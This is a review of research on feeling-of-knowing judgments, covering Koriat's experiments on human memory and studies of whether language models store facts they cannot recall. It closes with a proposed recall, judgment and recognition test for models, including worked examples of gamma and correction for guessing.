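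Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested the feeling of knowing (FOK) that follows a failed recall. In their 1992 experiments, people learned word pairs in which the first word was the cue and the second was the target to recall. To make some cues more familiar, the experimenters had people rate them beforehand for pleasantness. To make some targets easier to remember, they had people produce the target themselves instead of reading it. Producing the targets improved recall but not FOK, while rating the cues raised FOK but not recall. One would expect the opposite if the feeling came from the stored target. The separation was less clear with quiz questions, where showing people the target also raised FOK in one experiment.

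Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim found a similar result in 1993 using two lists of word pairs. When a cue from the first list was paired with a different target in the second, people who failed to recall the second target had a stronger feeling of knowing than they did for a new cue. Repeating the targets did not strengthen the feeling.

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) showed people arithmetic problems and asked them to decide very quickly whether to retrieve each answer from memory or work it out. Some problems were repeated, so people learned their answers. After practicing 25 + 39, people were also more likely to choose retrieval for 25 × 39, a problem they had not seen before and so could not have learned the answer to during the experiment. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing does not come only from early access to the answer.

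Familiarity also affects the feeling of *not* knowing. When a question is about something people have never heard of, they can say almost at once that they don't know the answer. When experimenters made the terms of unanswerable questions more familiar, people took longer to say "don't know" and more often wrongly claimed to know.

### Accessibility

In 1993, Koriat proposed that people start to search their memory and then judge by what comes to mind, such as letters, syllables, associations and images. In his account, the feeling of knowing is stronger when more of this material comes to mind and when it comes more easily. People can't tell directly whether the material is correct, so both wrong and right fragments should strengthen the feeling.

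In one experiment, people studied four-letter nonsense strings, wrote down whatever letters they could remember, and then rated their feeling of knowing (FOK), which was how likely they thought they were to recognize the string among similar ones. FOK rose with both the number of correct letters and the number of incorrect letters. For the same number of letters, it was higher when people began recalling them sooner. The judgments were fairly accurate, with an average gamma of 0.55 between FOK and recognition. But the number of letters written down, right or wrong, predicted recognition just as well, with a gamma of 0.58.

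Counting the clues that come to mind works because most of what people remember is true. An invented example shows how much the accuracy of their judgments depends on this. Suppose someone fails to recall 80 answers. For 40 of them, a clue comes to mind and the person says they would recognize the answer. For the other 40, nothing comes to mind and the person says they wouldn't. On a four-option test, the person guesses on the 40 questions without clues and gets 10 right. On the rest, a correct clue always leads to the correct option, and an incorrect clue to a wrong one.

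| Correct clues, out of 40 | "Yes" items right / wrong | "No" items right / wrong | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 / 10 | 10 / 30 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 / 30 | 10 / 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 / 36 | 10 / 30 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the 30 correct "yes" items and 30 wrong "no" items make 900 concordant pairs, against 100 discordant ones, so gamma is (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8. The person follows the same rule and says "yes" equally often in every row. Only the quality of the clues changes, and the judgments go from excellent to worse than chance. The accuracy of a monitor that detected correct answers in storage would not depend on the clues in this way.

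### Questions that mislead

Koriat's 1995 experiments tested for this pattern in general knowledge. In the first, 36 students at the University of Haifa tried to answer 95 questions in Hebrew. After each one they estimated their chance of picking the correct answer out of four, from 25 percent (a pure guess) to 100 percent. Then they took the four-option test.

Koriat gave each question two scores. *Accessibility* was the share of students who gave any answer, and *output-bound accuracy* was the share of those answers that were correct. Fourteen students answered the question about the first Roman emperor, but none said Augustus, so it had moderate accessibility and zero accuracy. Only six students answered the question about Bob Dylan's original family name, but all six said Zimmerman, so it had low accessibility and perfect accuracy. Koriat had deliberately included many questions like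 the one about the Roman emperor.

FOK was much higher when students had given an answer, even a wrong one. It averaged 94.8 percent after a correct answer, 84.2 percent after a wrong one and 59.1 percent after a blank. The blanks are more informative because they allow a comparison between students who gave no answer. Koriat took two sets of 37 questions that differed in accessibility (about 25 and 65 percent) but not in output-bound accuracy (about 54 percent in both). Among students who left a question blank, FOK was higher for the questions that had prompted many answers from other students. Recognition differed only slightly, at 50.1 against 44.2 percent, a gap that could easily have come from chance. Koriat's explanation is that a question that leads many people to some answer also brings more fragments to mind for those who don't reach one.

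Output-bound accuracy, by contrast, made little difference to how strong the feeling was, but it determined whether the feeling predicted recognition. The gamma between FOK and recognition was 0.69 for the 52 questions that mostly drew correct answers and −0.05 for the 37 that mostly drew wrong ones. When the analysis included only questions students had left blank, the values were 0.50 and −0.05. When students left a misleading question blank but had a strong FOK, they put their chance of recognizing the answer at 91.8 percent on average, but were right 36.3 percent of the time.

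In a second experiment, Koriat gave 30 new students five seconds per question to report a preliminary feeling of knowing and told them not to search for the answer. The later test had two options instead of four. Koriat matched the questions that mostly drew right answers with those that mostly drew wrong ones, so that both kinds prompted about the same number of answers, and added 36 questions that prompted hardly any. The results here exclude the few trials on which students produced an answer anyway.

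| Questions that mostly prompted | Mean preliminary FOK | Correct on the two-option test | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Wrong answers | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Few answers | 58.7% | 45.1% | 0.02 |

Students felt equally confident about the right-answer and wrong-answer questions, although they did far better on the right-answer ones. They felt much more confident about the wrong-answer questions than about those that prompted few answers, but did no better on them. For 24 of the 30 students, a stronger feeling of knowing on a misleading question went with a lower chance of getting it right. Disagreement among the wrong answers made no difference to the feeling of knowing, which was 77.5 percent for misleading questions that had drawn up to three different wrong answers and 78.4 percent for those that had drawn four or more. Someone weighing the evidence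 carefully would presumably be less sure when the candidate answers conflict.

All of this assumes that the answers some people give reveal the fragments that others have in mind. Koriat tested this in a third experiment by giving 18 students 30 seconds per question to write down any letters, syllable counts or other clues. When students could not answer, they wrote about 0.38 clues per question for both kinds of question that had drawn many answers, and 0.17 for the rest. The clues were more often correct for questions that had mostly drawn right answers. Feeling-of-knowing (FOK) judgments averaged 70.0 percent when students reported a clue and 59.3 percent when they reported none.

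That supports Koriat's assumption, but the reported clues don't fully explain the feeling. Even when students reported no clues, FOK was higher for questions that usually prompt answers. Either people notice more than they can write down, or something besides fragments, such as the familiarity of the question, contributes to the feeling. Koriat also found little direct link between the accuracy of the clues students reported and the accuracy of their judgments, perhaps because there were so few clues to analyze.

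The students also said whether the option they chose on the final test was the one they had been looking for. When they had left a misleading question blank and then chose the wrong option, they said yes 53.9 percent of the time. Their feeling had been right in a sense, since they had something in memory and recognized it, but it was the wrong answer.

### Familiarity first, then search

Cue familiarity and accessibility are hard to separate, because a familiar cue usually brings more to mind. In one of the 1993 experiments by Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim, making the cues familiar also led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that the two act in sequence. In their account, familiarity produces an initial feeling of knowing and determines whether people search their memory. If they do, what they retrieve can strengthen the feeling.

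One example is the question of which US state Yale University is in. None of the Israelis who saw it knew, but 42 percent gave an answer, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognizing the right state at 45 percent on average, but recognized it only 8 percent of the time. The same question about the College of William and Mary drew no answers, and people rightly felt that they didn't know. The responses differed because people had heard of Yale, not because there were fewer states to consider.

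To test the idea, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed and who choreographed the ballet *Swan Lake*, and asked the same two questions about a much less familiar ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. The ballet determined how familiar the question felt, while the profession determined how many candidates could come to mind, because people can name many more composers than choreographers. Across all 18 sets, a separate group of people had listed about seven members of the larger categories in 40 seconds and about two of the smaller ones.

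Forty students answered the questions and judged their chances of choosing the right answer on a four-option test. Their feeling of knowing averaged 49 percent for familiar subjects and 33 percent for unfamiliar ones. It was also higher for large categories (45 percent) than for small ones (38 percent), even though having more candidates should make the right one harder to find. As predicted, category size mattered mainly when the subject was familiar.

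Students recalled somewhat more answers to the familiar questions, despite an effort to match the difficulty, so a defender of direct access could argue that the feelings of knowing reflected this difference. Koriat and Levy-Sadot therefore looked only at the eight sets in which no student had answered any question correctly, and found the same pattern. Recognition over the whole experiment was 27.6 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The feelings varied systematically even though there was almost no knowledge for a monitor to detect.

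It seems well supported that both sources contribute, but the evidence for their order is weaker. In another experiment, people judged either as soon as they had read the question (after about two seconds on average) or after a ten-second delay. If familiarity acts first, the number of candidates should matter little to the quick judgments, but it mattered about as much as it did after the delay. In the quick judgments, people said "yes" to 48 percent of large-category questions and 35 percent of small-category ones. The effect depended reliably on familiarity only after the delay, but the difference between the two timings was not statistically significant. Two seconds may be long enough to start a search.

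### Accuracy without direct access

Koriat concluded in 1995 that people have no privileged access to their memories beyond what they can retrieve from them. The experiments support a slightly weaker claim, that familiarity and retrieved fragments can produce the feeling of knowing (FOK) and can account for both its usual accuracy and its failures. They don't rule out a faint additional signal from the stored answer, which could explain why people's FOK was about ten points higher after correct answers than after wrong ones. Koriat suggests instead that correct answers come to mind faster and that people respond to the speed. Students under the five-second limit did volunteer more answers to the questions that mostly drew correct ones. His explanation is plausible, and it makes the extra signal unnecessary.

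People who infer what they know, without direct access to a stored memory, can still use information that an observer lacks, because the fragments that come to mind are private. A friend could predict someone's recognition from how hard the questions are, but couldn't see that a word beginning with "s" had just occurred to that person. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, found that people's own FOK predicted their recognition better than the average FOK of other people did.

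In Koriat's first experiment, the gamma of 0.69 on ordinary questions looks like the product of an internal monitor. Only the misleading questions, which the same students judged in the same session, showed that it wasn't. A language model could likewise get a high AUROC on trivia either by detecting a stored answer or by responding to a well-known name in the question. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs questions like the one about Yale, in which the name is familiar but the answer isn't stored.

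## What language models can recognize but not recall

A feeling-of-knowing (FOK) experiment needs answers that the subject has in memory but fails to produce. People have plenty of these, such as words on the tip of the tongue, but it is less obvious that models do. If a model gave wrong answers only about facts it had never learned, it would recognize the right answers to those questions no better than chance, and no judgment could predict which ones it would pick.

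In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues measured how often models fail because they never stored a fact (an empty shelf) and how often they fail because they stored it but can't retrieve it (a lost key). Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

### Separating storage from recall

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test whether a model had stored this, the researchers gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the text. In a second version, they added a question after the same passage.

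To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions. In two direct questions, they gave the band and asked for the bassist, once in the article's wording and once in more casual wording. In two reverse questions, they gave the bassist and asked for the band. They also asked a multiple-choice version of each question.

Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers. The grade for a question q was

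g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counted as *encoded* if g(q) was above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions, and as *known* if g(q) was above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The researchers turned reasoning off for the storage questions so that models could not work out the answer, and ran the recall questions both with and without it. Refusals don't affect the grade, so a model that answered correctly once and declined seven times would get full marks, though such cases were rare.

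Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including these seven from 2025:

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
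| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts. Without reasoning, however, Gemini failed to recall 26 percent of the facts despite having stored them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. As Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion weights, the share of all the facts tested that they had stored but could not recall even with reasoning rose from 13 to 32 percent. But the larger models had also stored far more facts that they could fail to recall, and their recall improved a great deal too. Without reasoning, the smallest model recalled about 6 percent of the facts it had stored, and the largest recalled about 47 percent.

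Recall was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-visited fifth. It recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the obscure ones.

### How the definitions widen the gap

A fact counts as encoded with one success but as known only with four. Even a model with no special difficulty recalling facts would therefore show some gap between the number encoded and the number known.

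Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 percent, both reverse questions for 74 percent, and all four for only about 65 percent. An ordinary feeling-of-knowing experiment asks a question in one direction, so the relevant failure rate for direct questions is 17 percent of stored facts rather than 35 percent. That 17 percent is about 350 facts, which is enough for an experiment.

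Most of the widening seems to come from requiring correct answers in both directions, since the choice between formal and casual wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. For 40 to 50 percent of the facts counted as not known, the larger models failed only the reverse questions.

The storage test could err in the other direction by counting a good guess as a stored fact. The passages averaged 116 words, which might be enough context for a capable model to infer a missing name. The researchers tried to choose answers that were hard to guess, and Gemma 3 1B's low score suggests that the passages rarely reveal the answer. A larger model could still be better at guessing from the same clues. Testing models on similar passages about events after their training ended would show how often they guess correctly.

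The benchmark's facts are also more likely to be stored because they come from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training data. The 95 to 98 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of all facts that these models have stored. The figure depends little on the 0.5 threshold, though, since storage remained nearly complete for the strongest models even at 0.99.

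### Reverse questions and the reversal curse

In 2024, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse," in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. One explanation is that training stores the association in only one direction.

On WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. When they could choose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

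The evidence for a failure of recall is good, but it does not show that the model has learned the association in both directions. A multiple-choice question about which band Bobby Paterson formed includes "Love and Money" as an option. A model could start from that name, retrieve the band's bassist, going from band to bassist as the article does, and check whether he is Paterson. It would then recognize the answer without having any link from Paterson to the band.

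Either explanation would suit an FOK experiment, because it needs only answers that a model can recognize but not produce. Reverse questions look like a good source of such answers, but the published comparison reports average success over all stored facts. The experiment would have to record whether a model recognized the particular answers it had failed to recall, and allow for lucky guesses among the options.

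### What reasoning recovers

If models have stored the facts they fail to recall, reasoning before answering might recover them. In models trained to reason this way, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were stored but not known without it, compared with no more than about 20 percent of the facts that had failed the storage test. The storage and reasoning results support each other because the storage test involved no reasoning but still predicted where reasoning would help.

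Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's success on stored facts by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones, reducing the gap from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why reasoning helps models answer questions. Reasoning might produce more varied answers, so one is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might bring up related material that helps the model retrieve the answer, much as someone trying to remember a name might think back to where they heard it.

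Greater variety can't explain the results for the models trained to reason, because their eight answers became more consistently correct. It may explain the gains in most of the Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to think step by step and became less consistent. Inference is harder to exclude. The questions don't require several steps, but a model that has stored one fact about a band has probably stored others that it could use to work out the answer. The researchers prefer retrieval as the simpler explanation but don't claim to have ruled out inference.

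### Answers that models rank first but never generate

The storage test in WikiProfile gives a model roughly a paragraph of help. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for stored answers in the model's internal activity. It tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, three open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Each of the roughly 1,700 questions was about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author.

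For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was not among them. They then scored every distinct answer in four ways. Two scores used the probability of generating the answer. For the third, called P(True), they asked the model whether the answer was correct and took the probability that it would reply "True." The fourth came from a probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

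To compare the scores, they took every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and calculated how often the correct one scored higher. This measure is similar to an AUROC, but computed within a single question. The probe did better than the best of the other scores for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

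One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries, although it sometimes generated "Volvo". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, above all the answers involving BMW.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 percent of all questions, the model had stored the correct answer but never generated it, since the probe ranked that answer above every incorrect one. The figure was 7.2 percent when the correct answer also had to have a probability below 0.01.

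Some of these cases could be luck. If a model had produced only five different wrong answers to a question, a random score would rank the correct one first one time in six. But the probe's training made it less likely to rank these answers first. Its correct examples were the model's best guesses, while its incorrect examples came from more random sampling. A probe that had only learned to prefer likely answers would have ranked an answer the model never generated near the bottom.

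Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. This raised average accuracy from 21.2 percent, for the models' usual answers, to 23.7 percent. When they added the correct answer to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0 percent. The 8.3-point difference measures how much accuracy the models lost by failing to generate correct answers that the probe would have picked.

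P(True) is closer to a human recognition test because it uses the model's own response to an answer it is shown. It separated correct from incorrect answers better than the generation probabilities did in every comparison. The models could therefore often verify an answer they were unlikely to produce, even without a probe.

### Supplying the first token

Hearing the first sound of a word often helps a person who has it on the tip of their tongue. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried a similar cue with language models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. Their method, First-Token Cueing, starts the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and lets the model continue.

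They tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 270 million and 72 billion weights. The English questions came from three standard collections. The main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

The cue corrected between 22 and 49 percent of each model's errors. For all but the three models with the lowest accuracy, the figure was between 41 and 49 percent, with little difference between medium-sized and large models. The cue occasionally led a model to change a right answer to a wrong one, but every model gained many more correct answers than it lost. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, corrected 46.7 percent of its errors and got 4.2 percent of its previously correct answers wrong.

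A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. In the smaller of the two, a general phrase introducing an answer made almost no difference.

But a correct first token is also a hint. Someone who has no idea which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris if told that it starts with P. The results in other languages suggest that the amount of information in the cue matters. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the cue raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with 20.3 points for English versions of the same questions.

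Sok and colleagues give several reasons to think the cue does more than make guessing easier. If it worked only as a hint, cues that fit a single answer should help most. On questions where the model's leading first tokens did not include the correct start, they compared the result with the cue to the best result the model could have achieved by trying each of those tokens. Cues that fit only one answer in the dataset improved on that best result by about 8 points, while cues shared by 2 to 20 answers improved on it by 10 to 16 points, even though they revealed less about the answer.

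The cue also tended to correct the same errors as reasoning. The researchers had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times and checked whether any answer was correct. The cue corrected about 60 percent of the errors that reasoning fixed at least once. It corrected 27 percent of the others in the 8B model and 34 percent in the 70B model.

Sok and colleagues treat success in one of 16 attempts as a sign that the fact is stored, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues use a much stricter criterion, which tests storage without reasoning and requires a majority of correct answers. One success in 16 could be a lucky guess, and a question that is easy to guess would be easier to answer both with a cue and with repeated attempts. The overlap between questions answered in these two ways is therefore weaker evidence of storage than Sok and colleagues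 suggest.

### The crossed-cue control

Their best evidence comes from an experiment designed to separate recognition from hinting. For example, the answer to one question might be Paris and the answer to another London, with "P" and "L" as the first tokens. The experimenter presents each question with each token in turn as the start of the answer, so each token is correct for one question and wrong for the other.

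If the start of an answer only narrows the choice of cities, a model should be about as confident continuing "P" to "Paris" as "L" to "London", whichever question it is answering. If it has stored "Paris" as the answer to the first question, it should be more confident after "P" when answering that question. Each start is correct for one question and wrong for the other, so a token that always has an obvious continuation can't favor either result.

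Sok and colleagues paired questions from the same dataset whose answers were of the same type, such as people, places or dates. They used only questions for which the correct start was outside the set of most probable tokens that together have 95 percent of the probability. A cue seems most likely to be only a hint for these questions. They also compared starts to which the model had given similar probabilities, differing by a factor of no more than about 2.7. They measured confidence by entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens.

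| Model | Questions | More confident after the correct start |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% |

Chance is 50 percent, so all four models treated the correct start differently from an equally likely wrong one. The effect is moderate. If a model always preferred the correct start when it had stored the answer and otherwise chose at random, these results would mean it had stored the answers to between 20 and 33 percent of the questions.

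The models did not reject the wrong starts. Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer on 74 percent of questions after a correct start and on 78 percent after a wrong one, usually to an answer of the right type. Only its confidence differed between correct and wrong starts.

Partial knowledge might produce the same difference. A model that has stored only that a footballer is Brazilian, not who he is, could be more confident continuing a Portuguese name than an English one. The seven answer types are too broad to exclude this. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers repeated the test with narrower types, such as cities instead of places. The share of question pairs that favored the correct starts fell only from 72.2 to 68.8 percent, so broad categories don't explain most of the effect, though partial knowledge within a narrow category still could.

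### Naming failure in small models

A fourth study tested words instead of facts. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, gave three small models descriptions of 200 objects and asked for their names, as Brown and McNeill had done with students. A separate test gave the models each name and asked them to pick the matching description from four. One wrong description was of a similar object, and the other two were of unrelated objects.

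| Model | Named the object | Failed to name it, but selected the description | Failed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 30 | 65 | 27 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 148 | 33 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 138 | 39 | 6 |

The table leaves out objects with unclear or unusable results. The middle column resembles recognition without recall, though a model could often succeed by knowing roughly what kind of thing the word refers to. Qwen named so few objects that many of its failures may reflect difficulty with the task itself.

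Cárdenas Piepereit then looked for information about the name inside the models. One test copied a model's internal activity from reading the description into a prompt that asked for a name without describing anything. This made the correct name more probable than copying activity from other objects' descriptions did. The advantage was roughly 5 to 12 times larger, depending on the model, for objects the model had named than for comparable objects it had failed to name. A second test measured how closely the activity resembled the activity for the name itself, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that information about the name was reduced but not absent when naming failed.

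The study also tested whether the models represented objects less consistently when they could not name them. Phi-3-mini did not. SmolLM2 showed some sign of doing so, but the effect did not hold up under further checks, and Qwen had too few comparable pairs to tell. With 30 or 34 pairs in the two main comparisons, the study adds only a little evidence that models store knowledge they cannot recall.

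### Who can tell which failures are which?

WikiProfile, the probe and the crossed cues have different weaknesses, but all three point to some stored knowledge behind models' wrong answers. In each case, though, the researchers used the correct answer to find that knowledge, by building a passage around the answer, adding it to a list or supplying its first token. They did not ask any model, after it failed to recall an answer, whether it would recognize that answer.

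Calderon and colleagues point out that the strongest models can recall 10 to 20 percent of the facts only by reasoning, which takes time and computing power. A model with a good feeling of knowing could judge when that effort was worthwhile.

The experiments provide some signals that a feeling-of-knowing (FOK) judgment might use. In all 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, entropy at the first token of the answer helped predict whether the answer would be correct, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.83. But an FOK judgment has to separate wrong answers with a stored alternative from wrong answers without one, and a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones could be useless for that.

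Confidence in the continuation also does poorly at correcting the model's own wrong choices. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting once with each letter and digit. On questions where its original answer began with the wrong character, the model was more confident after the correct character than after a typical alternative 82.7 percent of the time, but more confident than after its own wrong choice only 39.9 percent of the time. The model resembles Koriat's students, who felt sure they would recognize an answer because a wrong one had come to mind. When the researchers used the model's probabilities to select among the 36 answers, accuracy rose only from 50.0 to 52.2 percent, although the set contained a correct answer to 64.2 percent of the questions.

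The strongest models are also hard to test because they have stored so many of the facts. GPT-5 had stored about 88 percent of the facts it did not know without reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro about 93 percent. If storage always led to recognition, either model could reply "I would recognize it" after every failure and be right about nine times in ten. Gemini had failed to store only about 40 of the 2,150 facts, too few for a useful measure of sensitivity. An experimenter would need to add many facts that the model has never learned.

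## A recall, judgment and recognition test for language models

An experimenter could run Hart's recall, judgment and recognition design on a language model with little more than a list of questions and a way to open new conversations, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have done so. The protocol proposed below draws on the human experiments and on studies of language models that covered part of the design.

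Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, came closest to running this test. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers, and also had it pick each paper's authors from four lists. It picked the right list for 93.9 percent of the papers whose authors it had mostly failed to name, but they did not ask it to predict whether it would pick correctly. The studies by Sok and colleagues and by Cárdenas Piepereit, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, also lack this prediction step.

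Other researchers collect a judgment but leave out the recognition test. Fu and colleagues score answerability on all questions, and *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) uses "feeling of knowing" for a judgment a model makes before it starts solving a problem.

### The procedure

1. Choose short factual questions with one correct answer each, and write three wrong options for every question.
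2. Ask each question 20 times, each time in a new conversation with web search turned off. Call a question unrecalled if none of the 20 answers is correct.
3. In a new conversation, show the model the question without any options. Explain that a later test will offer four answers, and ask whether the model would pick the correct one. Record the reply and the probability of "yes".
4. In another new conversation, show the question with the four options in random order, and record the choice.
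5. Compare the judgments with the choices, using only the unrecalled questions.

Steps 3 and 4 can come in either order, because neither conversation can affect the other. Judgments are useful for every question, including those the model can answer. If the model often replies "no" to questions it answers correctly all 20 times, it has probably misunderstood the instruction.

The wording in step 3 matters because a model might treat "Would you pick the correct answer?" as if it meant "Do you know the answer?" To check for this, the experimenter can ask the two questions in separate conversations. If they give nearly the same probabilities, the model is judging answerability in both cases. A model that can report a feeling of knowing (FOK) should predict recognition better when asked about recognition than when asked whether it knows the answer.

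Reasoning should be either on for every step or off for every step. If the model reasons only during the judgment, it may retrieve the answer it failed to give in step 2. Its "yes" would then show only that reasoning helps recall, which is already known.

### How many failures make a question unrecalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a question as recalled only if the model answers it correctly in more than half of eight tries. That would be too lenient a test of failed recall here, because a question the model got right three times in eight would count as unrecalled. A "yes" about such a question might only reflect that the model can often produce the answer.

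A stricter rule counts an answer as unrecalled only if the model never gives it, but a model that sometimes recalls the answer can still fail every try by chance. If it answers a question correctly 10 percent of the time, it has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row and a 12 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row. More tries make it less likely that such an answer is counted as unrecalled, but they can't show that an answer is missing from memory. Gekhman and colleagues found cases where a probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries.

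A strict threshold also requires many questions. If a model fails 15 percent of them on all 20 tries, the test would need about 2,000 questions to yield 300 unrecalled ones.

### Showing the model its failed attempt

A feeling of knowing (FOK) follows a failed attempt at recall, but in step 3 the model has no record of having tried. The basic protocol therefore tests whether a model that can't recall an answer can predict if it will recognize it. To collect an FOK judgment in the full sense, the experimenter has to put a failed attempt into the conversation.

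This is easy to do by pasting in one of the 20 wrong answers. For most models, it is nearly the same as continuing the original conversation, because the model receives the same text either way. The exception is when the software removes the model's earlier reasoning between turns.

The meaning of the judgment then depends on whether the model is also told that its answer was wrong. For example, Gemma 2 9B was likely to answer "BMW" when asked which company produces the Volvo B58. If it sees that answer without being told it was wrong, it may reply "yes" because it expects to find BMW among the options. That reply mostly reflects retrospective confidence in a wrong answer. Koriat's students likewise gave much higher judgments after a wrong answer than after a blank.

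If the experimenter tells the model that "BMW" was wrong, as Nelson and colleagues did with their students, the model can rule it out when judging what else it might recognize. The recognition test then has to rule out BMW too, either by showing the model its failed attempt again or by leaving BMW out of the options. Otherwise the model may choose BMW again, and a well-founded "yes, I would recognize the answer" will look like a mistake.

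Telling the model that its recall attempt failed will probably make it answer "yes" less often overall, which alone would change its calibration but not its sensitivity. A rise in sensitivity would be more interesting, because it would mean that the attempt had given the model useful information about its own memory. The experimenter could check whether it matters that the attempt was the model's own by instead showing it another model's wrong answer to the same question.

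### A worked example

Suppose a model leaves 300 questions unrecalled, and the judgments and recognition tests come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Judgment | Recognized | Not recognized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| "No" | 63 | 77 | 140 |
| Total | 175 | 125 | 300 |

The model recognized 70 percent of the answers it said it would recognize and 45 percent of the others. There are 112 × 77 = 8,624 concordant pairs and 48 × 63 = 3,024 discordant ones, so

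gamma = (8,624 − 3,024) / (8,624 + 3,024) ≈ 0.48

The hit rate is 112/175, or 0.64, and the false-alarm rate is 48/125, or 0.384. Type-2 d′ is therefore 0.358 + 0.295, or about 0.65. The judgments agree with the results on 63 percent of the questions, while always saying "yes" would agree on 58 percent.

This model would have some information about which answers it could recognize, but the estimate is rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for gamma runs from about 0.28 to 0.64, so 300 questions are enough to show that sensitivity is above zero but too few to rank two models with similar scores.

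### Correcting for guessing

The model recognized 175 of 300 answers, or 58 percent, but it would have got about 25 percent right by choosing at random. If it knows a share r of the answers and guesses the rest, the share it gets right is p = r + (1 − r)/4. Solving for r gives the correction that Zhong and colleagues use:

r = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

Here r is (0.583 − 0.25)/0.75, or 44 percent. About 133 of the 175 correct choices reflect recognition, and the other 42 were lucky.

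Lucky guesses also make the judgments look less accurate than they are. Correcting each row of the table separately leaves 96 recognized answers among the 160 "yes" judgments and about 37 among the 140 "no" judgments, which raises gamma from 0.48 to 0.61. The higher value depends on the guessing model being right, so an experimenter should report both.

The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to choose any option, but it can often do better. If it can always rule out one option as implausible, its chance of a lucky guess is one in three, and the corrected share drops to 37.5 percent. Models can also find correct options when the question is missing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) uses 180 written records of models' reasoning on such tests to describe their methods, which include not only using superficial cues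 but also recalling facts about the options and inferring the hidden question.

The protocol should therefore include a test with the options alone. If the model gets 40 percent right without seeing the questions, replacing 0.25 with 0.40 in the formula (and 0.75 with 0.60) reduces the corrected share to 31 percent. This correction may be too severe, since some of the 40 percent comes from real knowledge of the subject. The two corrections give a plausible range.

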